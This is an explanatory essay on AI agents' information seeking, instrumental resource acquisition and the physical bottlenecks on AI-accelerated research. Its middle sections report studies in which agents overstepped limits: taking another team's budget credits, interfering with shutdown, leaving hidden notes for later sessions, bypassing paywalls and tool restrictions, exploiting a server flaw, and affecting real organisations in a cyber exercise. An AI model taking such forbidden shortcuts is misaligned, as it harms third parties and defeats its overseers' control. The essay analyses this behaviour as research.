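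The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. The cases were also simulated, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the results don't establish what would happen to patients. A bigger difficulty for studying information gathering is that the score combines choosing tests with interpreting their results. A doctor might order exactly the right tests and still fail to recognise a rare disease. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, which could have helped with either ability. Giving the physicians and the system the complete case file and measuring how much the gap narrowed would show how much of the system's advantage comes from choosing tests well.

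### Ignoring information in plain sight

An agent that asks good questions may still overlook an answer it wasn't expecting. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In some tasks it was in a file called "solution". In others, the help page listed a command described as returning the complete solution.

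| Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

Opening a short file takes almost no effort, so by Good's theorem an ideal agent would do it if the contents could change what it did next. Reluctance to do something that looks like cheating doesn't explain very well why an agent might leave the file alone. On the command-line tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the solutions it saw when it reasoned briefly and 46 per cent when it reasoned at length. On the software tasks, agents were less likely to use a solution they had seen if they also had a special tool for editing files, and it is hard to see why that tool would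 make them more reluctant to cheat.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a familiar tool follow a routine from training instead of examining their surroundings. Telling an agent to investigate every file it found made it use more of the available solutions. This instruction also gave the best results on the original command-line tasks, which had no solution to find. Even with the most favourable settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs. The models date from 2025, and later ones may be more observant.

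### Are language-model agents curious?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) cites this result to support the broader claim that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the learning-progress reward, is one of the co-authors. The paper starts from the fact that a language model's parameters don't change while it is in use, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next word. An agent can sample more varied answers, search through many lines of reasoning or retrieve documents, but this only changes the text that goes into the model or the way a program picks from its output.

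They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once.

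An agent with "open-ended" curiosity would also decide for itself what to investigate. For example, an agent studying a new material might think of many hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and note each failure. On this account, that agent is only sampling, whereas a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them. Amayuelas and colleagues think a few existing systems do something like this. One of them, AutoDiscovery, records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis to be true before and after an experiment on real data, and searches for hypotheses where this rating changes most.

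The main reply is that language models learn in context. A model predicts the next observation better after reading twenty observations than after reading none, although its parameters haven't changed. Some researchers interpret this as implicit Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning could satisfy the first two conditions, but they argue that it doesn't by itself make an agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears once the observations leave the context.

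The reply is stronger than they allow. The ideal agent in Good's theorem also turns evidence into probabilities by a fixed rule, and only its evidence grows. An agent can therefore learn with fixed parameters, and the reasoning models in ProteinWorld came close to ideal updating without any change to their parameters. Saved notes could meet the fourth condition, as Amayuelas and colleagues agree, if the agent uses them to decide what to investigate next.

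The remaining condition is that the agent acts in order to learn. The suggested test is to offer it several actions of similar value to its task. A curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and the preference should disappear when the experimenters remove its reward for learning. This is a good test for built-in curiosity, but an agent that wants information only as a means could fail it. If each action's value to the task already includes the benefit of what the agent would learn, such an agent has no reason to prefer the more informative action. It might still seek information whenever it would help with the task, which is all that a convergent instrumental goal requires.

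### Access that nobody gave them

An agent that lacks something may also try to get it without permission. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven office-like tasks at a command line, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service will soon slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can reduce the service's resource use and ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include using a more privileged account to get computing resources sooner, interfering with a shutdown, and leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

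Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers judged runs mainly by the state of the computer system afterwards rather than by the agent's explanation. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Six of the conditions show what affected how often they did so.

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
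| The same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

Agents took forbidden shortcuts mostly when they had no other way to finish, and even then in only 18 per cent of runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 covered a 500-credit shortfall by taking credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut.

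These figures measure willingness to get around a rule more than a tendency to seek information. Three tasks, which involved taking credits, overriding a maintenance pause and keeping a machine running, produced 73 of the cases. The other four tasks produced 13 in total, and they include the ones closest to seeking computing power or stored data, which involved the privileged account and the hidden notes.

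AI companies have reported cases where agents bypassed restrictions to get information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. In two of them, Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token and got round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact, and it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cases show that such behaviour happens outside artificial tests, but they can't show how common it is because they don't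 include the occasions when Claude met a restriction and stopped.

A more serious incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Because the model had been told to break into something, this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations for escapes from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited openings left by configuration mistakes, but that none had broken through a sandbox's boundary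 to reach outside resources.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that these agents were trying to finish the task. A transcript review in *Instrumental Choices* confirmed that 83 of the shortcuts served the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. Anthropic similarly found in September 2026 that the models involved in other incidents during cybersecurity exercises pursued nothing beyond the exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

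A habit from training could produce much the same behaviour. A model that has been rewarded for completing thousands of exercises may treat any obstacle as part of the puzzle, even one put there deliberately. This would help explain why models with identical incentives behaved so differently, with Gemini 3 Flash taking shortcuts in 17.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. It also fits one of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, in which researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. A habit of looking for another way when blocked fits the evidence well, but a habit of taking every available shortcut doesn't, since agents took a useless one only once in 210 runs.

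The third possibility is that the agents have a general instrumental goal of gaining access, because access is useful for most things they might want to do. Such agents should sometimes acquire more access than their task needs, or keep it afterwards. There is little sign of this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users. When they repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did an approved way of reporting the problem. An agent that strongly wanted access for its own future use would probably not give it up so easily.

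Taking another team's credits to finish a task is instrumental behaviour, but the convergence thesis makes the further claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same things. The agents in these studies all had much the same goal, to do what somebody had asked, so their behaviour can't confirm or refute the thesis. The evidence suggests that they acted to finish the task, perhaps with habit strengthening that tendency, but it doesn't separate the two explanations.

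### A test with a fixed budget

An experiment could separate them by giving an agent a budget of, say, 100 credits per problem to spend on observations, experiments or thinking time. Some problems, like factoring a number, would need only thinking. Others would need observations, like estimating the bias of the bent coin, or experiments, like finding out whether a bacterium causes inflammation in mice. For simple problems, the experimenters could calculate the best way to spend the credits and compare it with what the agent bought.

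That would measure how well the agent recognises what it lacks. To learn why it buys anything, the experimenters would also give it problems it has already solved. In some, everything it bought would expire at the end, while in others it could buy lasting access, such as a permanent database connection, and keep it for later tasks that nobody has described.

| Situation | Agent that wants to finish the task | Agent with a habit from training | Agent with a general instrumental goal |
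|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a fact | Buys observations or experiments | Buys whatever paid off in training | Buys observations or experiments |
| It needs a calculation | Buys thinking time | Buys whatever paid off in training | Buys thinking time |
| It has the answer, and purchases expire | Buys nothing | May go on buying | Buys nothing |
| It has the answer, and access lasts | Buys nothing | May go on buying | Buys lasting access |

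An agent might buy lasting access only because it thinks its user would want it to be prepared, so in one version of the test the user should ask it to return any unspent credits. The experimenters should also repeat the test with agents trained to pursue very different goals. If all of them preferred lasting access, that would be evidence of convergence. Another version, run in a sealed environment, should add a cheaper source that the rules forbid, to test whether an agent that seeks access will break rules to get it.

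Several studies contain parts of this test. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* resembles the rows where the agent already has the answer, but the agents had nothing to buy. Microsoft's medical benchmark counts the cost of tests but not of thinking. Dutta and colleagues come closest. In one of their experiments, a system had to write a product description without knowing the tone, length and format the user wanted. It could ask about each, and was charged 24 tokens for the first question, 48 for the second and 72 for the third. Software then checked the length and format but not the tone. When the system asked no questions, about 4 per cent of descriptions passed, and each took about 112 tokens. When it asked up to two well-chosen questions, 37.5 per cent passed, and each took about 219 tokens.

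But a programmed rule decided which questions to buy, so we can't tell from the result what a language model would have bought. None of these studies lets an agent divide one budget between observations, experiments and thinking. Experimenters usually set the amount of thinking, as Engländer and colleagues did when they switched gpt-oss-120b between low, medium and high reasoning. In the budget test, the agent would have to decide how much to think, and would have to give up observations to think more.

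## Where access to the physical world becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and the researchers spend 20 of them thinking and 80 waiting for experiments. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 80 weeks, so it would finish only 1.25 times as fast. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed half as many, it would finish in 40 weeks, or 2.5 times as fast.

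More generally, let *w* be the share of the original time that goes on waiting. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast and divides the waiting by *c*, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *w*)/*s* + *w*/*c*)

If *w* is 0.8 and the experiments stay the same, thinking ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.22, and thinking even faster adds almost nothing. To finish the project ten times as fast, even an infinitely fast thinker would have to cut the 80 weeks of waiting to 10.

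Whether it could do so depends on why it has to wait. Suppose the 80 weeks consist of 40 two-week experiments in a single laboratory. If the experiments are independent, the problem is limited throughput. Forty laboratories could run them all in two weeks, and the AI would finish the project 50 times as fast. But if researchers need each result to plan the next experiment, the problem is serial delay, and using forty laboratories would save no time.

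Careful planning can sometimes remove a serial delay. The technician who had to find one faulty part among eight ran three tests in a row, choosing each based on the previous result. If she could wire a part to several testers at once, she could number the parts in binary and run all three tests at the same time, one for each digit.

Two other obstacles remain however many laboratories an AI has. The data it needs may never have been recorded, such as the signs that tell an experienced nurse a patient is getting worse. A regulator, a patient or the owner of some records may also refuse permission.

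Fields differ a great deal in which of these obstacles matter, as this rough comparison shows.

| Field | Serial delay | What limits throughput | Missing data | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very little | Computing power | Very little, since the axioms fix the answer | Hardly anyone's |
| AI research | Large training runs take months | Computing power | Researchers' unwritten know-how | The owner of the computers |
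| Protein design | Making and testing each batch | Laboratory capacity | Which designs work | A laboratory that will make them |
| Drug development | Following patients for years | Patients who can enrol | What the drug does in a human body | Patients and regulators |
| Running a company | Results take months or decades | Companies willing to take part | What managers do but don't write down | Owners, staff and customers |

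OpenAI says AI has made its most visible progress in mathematics and theoretical physics partly because people can rigorously check ideas in those fields without a physical experiment, whereas most advances in biology depend on laboratory work.

### When the laboratory is a computer

AI research is an experimental science, but its experiments run mostly on computers. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers train a model with it and measure the result. The program, the data and the random numbers determine that result, so in principle the experiment is a very long calculation. An agent that wants to run experiments in this field therefore wants compute, and an observer couldn't tell from its purchases whether it wanted the compute for experiments or for reasoning.

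The experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. The paper treats compute for experiments as a separate input from the compute that runs AI researchers, because a company could have plenty of one and too little of the other.

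If AI systems took over the research, a company might have the equivalent of millions of researchers and the same number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much faster progress could then become. Forethought is a research organisation, and a software intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. The argument for a limit uses a standard formula from economics:

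*Y* = [α*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, all measured relative to today. The weight α is usually set at one half, and ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour cannot raise the pace of progress above a certain limit.

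| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

This is the source of the claim that unlimited researchers would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 30. The 100-week project calculation is a special case of the same formula, with α at 0.8 and ρ at −1, which gives a ceiling of 1.25. When ρ is −1, thinking can't replace any of the waiting. Choosing better experiments is one way to replace some of it, which the formula would represent as a higher ρ.

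The figure of 30 therefore depends almost entirely on ρ, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. The research group Epoch AI has used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing.

Forethought doubts that such estimates carry over. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but the argument requires them to hold over factors of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers of the same kind, not of making the workers cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also often learn from small models what will work in large ones, whereas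 a factory can't do its work on a miniature production line.

A further objection is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so there must now be fewer of these large experiments, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that spends a hundred times as much on computing may be able to run as many large experiments as before, even if the world runs fewer.

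Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. If so, the ceiling is at least 30, and a shortage of compute would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute went with a 2.58 per cent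 rise in compute per researcher. Any value above 1 would mean that limited compute does not put a ceiling on progress. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

They had only 27 observations and don't know which version is right. They also had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that nine tenths of OpenAI's compute went on experiments, although the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed as models grew.

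Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the number of times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of research effort stays above 1. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, historical data give central estimates of this number between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the number to roughly a third of what it would otherwise be, which puts it below 1. Whether AI research can keep accelerating on existing chips therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think that only more data from AI companies can settle this.

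AI research has a serial delay too. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, although researchers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Once an AI has got all it can from its existing chips, the physical world limits it again, because new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

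### Proteins and patients

In biology, many experiments can't be run on a computer. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. One aim was to make small proteins that stick to a chosen target, which is often the first step towards a drug. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked out candidates. A laboratory made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets.

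Both GPT-6.2 and the specialised models were presumably selecting for proteins that would bind, but about nine in ten of their picks did not. They could not compute what distinguished the successes from the failures. The models did better when they had more to start from. OpenAI's models also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, small antibodies from an existing family, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound.

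Even so, better design has made many experiments unnecessary. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, says that early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that bound, while recent methods need tens or hundreds. In the speed-up formula, *c* would be about a thousand for this step. Compute isn't the only reason for the gain, though, because the design programs learned from protein structures that scientists had measured over decades.

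Shanehsazzadeh gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview a long set of instructions, a budget for renting processors and a list of 16 targets. The models worked for one or two days without human help on any design decision, and ranked 30 protein designs for each target. Two independent laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27 per cent) bound, and the rate was 49 per cent among the designs that the models had ranked first.

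The project also suggests that spending more on computing can replace some laboratory work. When Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once with a $50,000 computing budget, about $3,600 per target, 26.7 per cent of its designs bound. When it worked on each target separately with $10,000 for each, 35.1 per cent did. A laboratory would have to test about 3.7 designs for every success with the smaller budget per target, and about 2.8 with the larger one. The two sets of targets weren't quite the same, so the extra money may not explain the whole difference.

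Two of the failures show the limits of this approach. None of the designs bound to the bacterial protein MBP. Another target clumped together in the laboratory and stuck to the measuring equipment, so the tests of 120 designs gave no result. More design work would not have fixed that problem, and an AI would have needed a different experiment.

Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with the help of AI. Phase 3 is the large final trial before a company asks for approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

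Most of that time is serial delay, because lung scarring develops slowly and doctors have to wait to see whether the drug slows it. An AI that discovered an equally promising drug in an afternoon would face the same wait. It could discover a hundred such drugs and have them tested at the same time, which would raise the number of new medicines per decade but wouldn't make any of them arrive sooner. Each trial would also need enough patients and the regulator's approval.

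An AI might help most by predicting failures so that fewer trials fail, or by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts how a patient's lungs will do years later. But researchers could establish that a sign is reliable only by following patients for years, or by finding records from others who have already done so.

These delays may slow attackers less than defenders, because an attacker may need much less physical access. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person after another.

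### Robotic laboratories in 2026

Robots can help when throughput is the limit. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston. The model proposed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, robots mixed the ingredients and measured the yield, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Machine Herald (2026) reported that in six months the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, or around 200 mixtures a day. It produced about 150,000 data points. The cost of the protein fell from a previous best of $698 a gram to $422, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports as a 40 per cent reduction.

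In this real example, the AI had full experimental access, since it set the conditions and saw the results. According to OpenAI, in an earlier project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient over several rounds of laboratory work, partly by introducing a new mechanism.

The researchers had chosen an unusually convenient problem for the robots. The protein was a version of the one that makes some jellyfish glow, so a machine could read the result quickly from the brightness. In Scientific American, Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says that designing the best experiment is usually a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard to find and hard to check.

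The Decoder reported that when the team tried to carry the results over to twelve other proteins, it could detect only six with a standard method. People also still had to handle the chemicals and oversee changes to the procedure. Optimising a recipe for one glowing protein is far from giving an AI a laboratory where it can investigate any question.

Faster robots would mostly ease limits on throughput. They can also shorten serial delays when an experiment is waiting for a technician, but not when it is waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. A laboratory like Ginkgo's would not shorten the rentosertib trial, but it could improve the choice of drugs that enter such trials, which might be worth more in the long run.

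### Does progress have to wait for data from the world?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued that greater intelligence brings limited returns when something else is scarce. He discussed limits set by the speed of the outside world, the need for data, complexity, human institutions and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei expected these obstacles to hold AI back at first, and expected AI to find ways around many of them later. He predicted that, with AI, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

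If biologists spent 80 per cent of their time waiting for experiments, AI could achieve this tenfold speed-up only by cutting the waiting to an eighth, even if its thinking took no time. The advances in protein design suggest this is quite possible for some steps. It is harder to see how AI would shorten the long trials at the end that much, unless it found much better ways to measure whether a treatment works or regulators accepted shorter trials.

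The more recent dispute is about what happens if AI systems automate AI research inside a data centre. Would they soon be superhuman at everything else as well? Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they would not, for three reasons:

1. AI systems get good at what they can practise, rather than becoming better at everything as they become more intelligent.
2. For most tasks, companies don't have data to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of code, but for most other work it contains descriptions of the work and not a record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
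3. Simulation can't fill the gap, because the AI would have no way to tell whether its simulated practice was making it better at the real task.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An isolated AI could keep raising its test scores without improving at what the tests are meant to measure. Reed's evidence is that project maintainers would reject almost half the software fixes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. He concludes that abilities outside coding and AI research will depend mainly on companies deploying AI in the world and collecting what it learns.

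He adds that some data don't exist yet. Nobody knows whether customers will like a new product until somebody offers it to them, and a data centre can't calculate their reactions beforehand.

Cunningham and colleagues model a similar possibility mathematically. They separate the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad abilities lag behind for lack of data. Their model shows this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

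Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that Reed's argument applies to today's learning methods, which need far more examples than a person does. A teenager, for example, learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. AI systems that had automated their own research would look for a better method, and an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a new job from a modest amount of messy data. Forethought therefore expects missing data to delay progress by months rather than stop it.

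The reply depends on the difference between a trained model and the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the procedure behind AlphaZero produced expert networks for both games. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. So a learning method developed on digital tasks might also work on physical ones.

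These examples support only part of the claim. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and most jobs have neither. The Transformer carried over to new kinds of data, but people trained it on enormous quantities of each. It is evidence that one design can learn many things, but much weaker evidence that it can learn them from a few examples. Humans are better evidence, since the same brain can learn to hunt, read and do string theory. But they show only that such learning is possible, not that AI systems could discover how to do it from inside a data centre. Reed doubts that AI systems could compare learning methods without realistic problems to test them on. Forethought answers that companies could test methods on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones. That sounds workable, though the physical tasks would bring back some of the delay.

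To estimate how long collecting the data would take, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. In four months they would produce about 300 years of recordings per occupation. Forethought admits that many companies would refuse, since their private data set them apart from competitors. An AI company might offer to buy the data, or to train a separate system that only the data's owner could use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year.

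Reed is much less hopeful about such schemes. He said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt wouldn't work and small problems would stretch the process over several years. The history of self-driving cars partly supports him. Like AlphaZero, they improved through repeated trial and error, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical difficulties limited how quickly engineers could run each trial and learn from it.

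Recordings would help most with jobs that people already do well. As the example of the mice and their gut bacteria showed, watching doesn't reveal what would happen if somebody did something new. Three hundred years of film of Alzheimer's researchers would teach an AI a lot of biology, but it would not contain a cure, because the researchers don't have one. The AI would still have to run experiments. Learning efficiently would reduce the number it needed (*c* in the speed-up formula), but couldn't reduce it to zero. Reed is right that no learner can learn from data that don't exist, but as Forethought points out, an AI can collect them, and for an ordinary office job that may well be quick.

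Each side relies on an untested premise. Reed's argument holds only if AI systems can't develop a very efficient way of learning without broad experience of the world, or if collecting the data afterwards would take years even for an efficient learner. Forethought's argument requires an efficient learning method that can be discovered on mostly digital tasks and is reliable outside them, as well as people who are willing to share what they know. It also requires AI research to become fully automated first, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data might delay that significantly. Amodei's forecast depends on AI shortening experiments or running many more of them in parallel, and it would not be refuted if Reed were right about ordinary jobs.

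Chan and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect data to be a much weaker limit in AI research, where a system can test a change and quickly see the result, than in fields such as biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence so far, but it includes no estimate of how long anything would take.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying exactly what the AI can do and which actuators it has, and then estimating the time and resources the AI would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy. Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour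 could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks.

We can already do a rough version of the exercise for two of the cases above. With today's laboratories and rules, an unlimited number of brilliant AI scientists would need a day or two to design a small protein that binds to a new target, plus however long a laboratory takes to make and test 30 proteins. To get a new drug for lung scarring approved, they would need the earlier trials and then, if rentosertib is a guide, another three or four years.

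## What this changes in the argument that AI would seek resources

An AI that has to wait for laboratory results or for patients to recover depends on things that people control. The best-known argument for expecting conflict with AI, however, is about things it could simply take. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate possible threats to itself. He adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

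The argument needs four premises:

1. The resource is useful for almost any goal.
2. Having more of it goes on being useful.
3. The supply is limited, and others want it too.
4. Getting it conflicts with people's interests.

| Premise | Compute | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for almost any goal | Roughly true, since the same chips can run any program | True in general, but any one fact is useless for most goals |
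| More goes on being useful | True for open-ended goals such as calculating pi | True until no further fact would change a decision, which may be soon or never |
| Limited and contested | True, since a chip can't do two people's work at once | False for published facts, true for instruments, laboratory time and secrets |
| Conflicts with people's interests | True if the agent takes chips, electricity or land that people need | False for reading a library, true for spying and reckless experiments |

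### Useful in general, useless in particular

The argument that information is useful for almost any goal is slightly stronger than the same argument for compute. Tarsney calls his argument for money, energy and compute "a bit more tenuous" than the one for information.

Compute is much more interchangeable than information, however. A processor that searches for chess moves today can search for drugs tomorrow, whereas a tide table is useful to a harbour pilot and hardly anyone else. Even if every agent wants some information, which information it wants depends on its goal. Someone who knew nothing about that goal could guess that the agent would want more processors, but not which of a company's million files it would open. The agent may not know which files are useful until it has looked, so it might open many of them.

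Bostrom argues that extra resources would remain useful even to a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build defences, or to build computers that worked out better ways of using what it had at home. Each addition might help less than the last, but he expects the effort of acquiring more to fall as well, because the agent would have to launch only one self-copying space probe.

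How long new information stays useful depends on the agent's goal. The pi calculator needs facts about the world only to build and protect its computers, because the digits of pi don't depend on anything it could observe. An agent that builds a bridge has to survey the ground, but perhaps only once. An agent that controls a chaotic system needs new observations for as long as it is in charge.

### Thirty-two paperclips

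An agent with a modest goal may still seek a lot of information. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can always count them again after making them, and it would keep acquiring resources to do so.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there really are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and after the first count it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake. Each recount cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was, because the agent corrects any mistake it finds. The first recount raises its expected utility by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. If the effort of each recount also reduces utility by a billionth, the agent stops after seven recounts. If the reduction is a millionth of that, it stops after thirteen. It keeps recounting for ever only if the effort doesn't reduce utility.

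This is less unrealistic than it sounds, because only losses in the agent's own utility count. An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips loses nothing by using up other people's electricity, and after finishing that task it may have no better use for its time.

The agent would also want different kinds of evidence. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that its camera shows 32 paperclips whatever is on the table, another billion pictures from that camera won't remove the doubt. A set of scales might reduce it, and an independent inspector might reduce it further. Counting to 32 takes almost no processing, so the agent would want far more information than compute, at least until it began to doubt its own reasoning.

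A designer could remove the incentive to keep testing. An agent told to stop once it was 99.9 per cent sure it had succeeded would recount once. An agent that lost a little utility for every unit of electricity used would also stop early, provided it counted the electricity its helpers used. The endless testing comes from trying to make success as probable as possible, and an agent with a much more ambitious goal could do the same.

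### Shared facts and contested instruments

A thousand agents that each need a processor for an hour need a thousand hours of processor time, but if they all need the melting point of the same alloy, one measurement is enough. Omohundro expects agents to hurry to acquire resources, partly to use them for longer and partly to prevent others from using them. But an agent that learns a melting point first doesn't stop others from learning it. It might even do better to wait for somebody else to make the measurement and publish it.

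Tarsney makes a similar point about power. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

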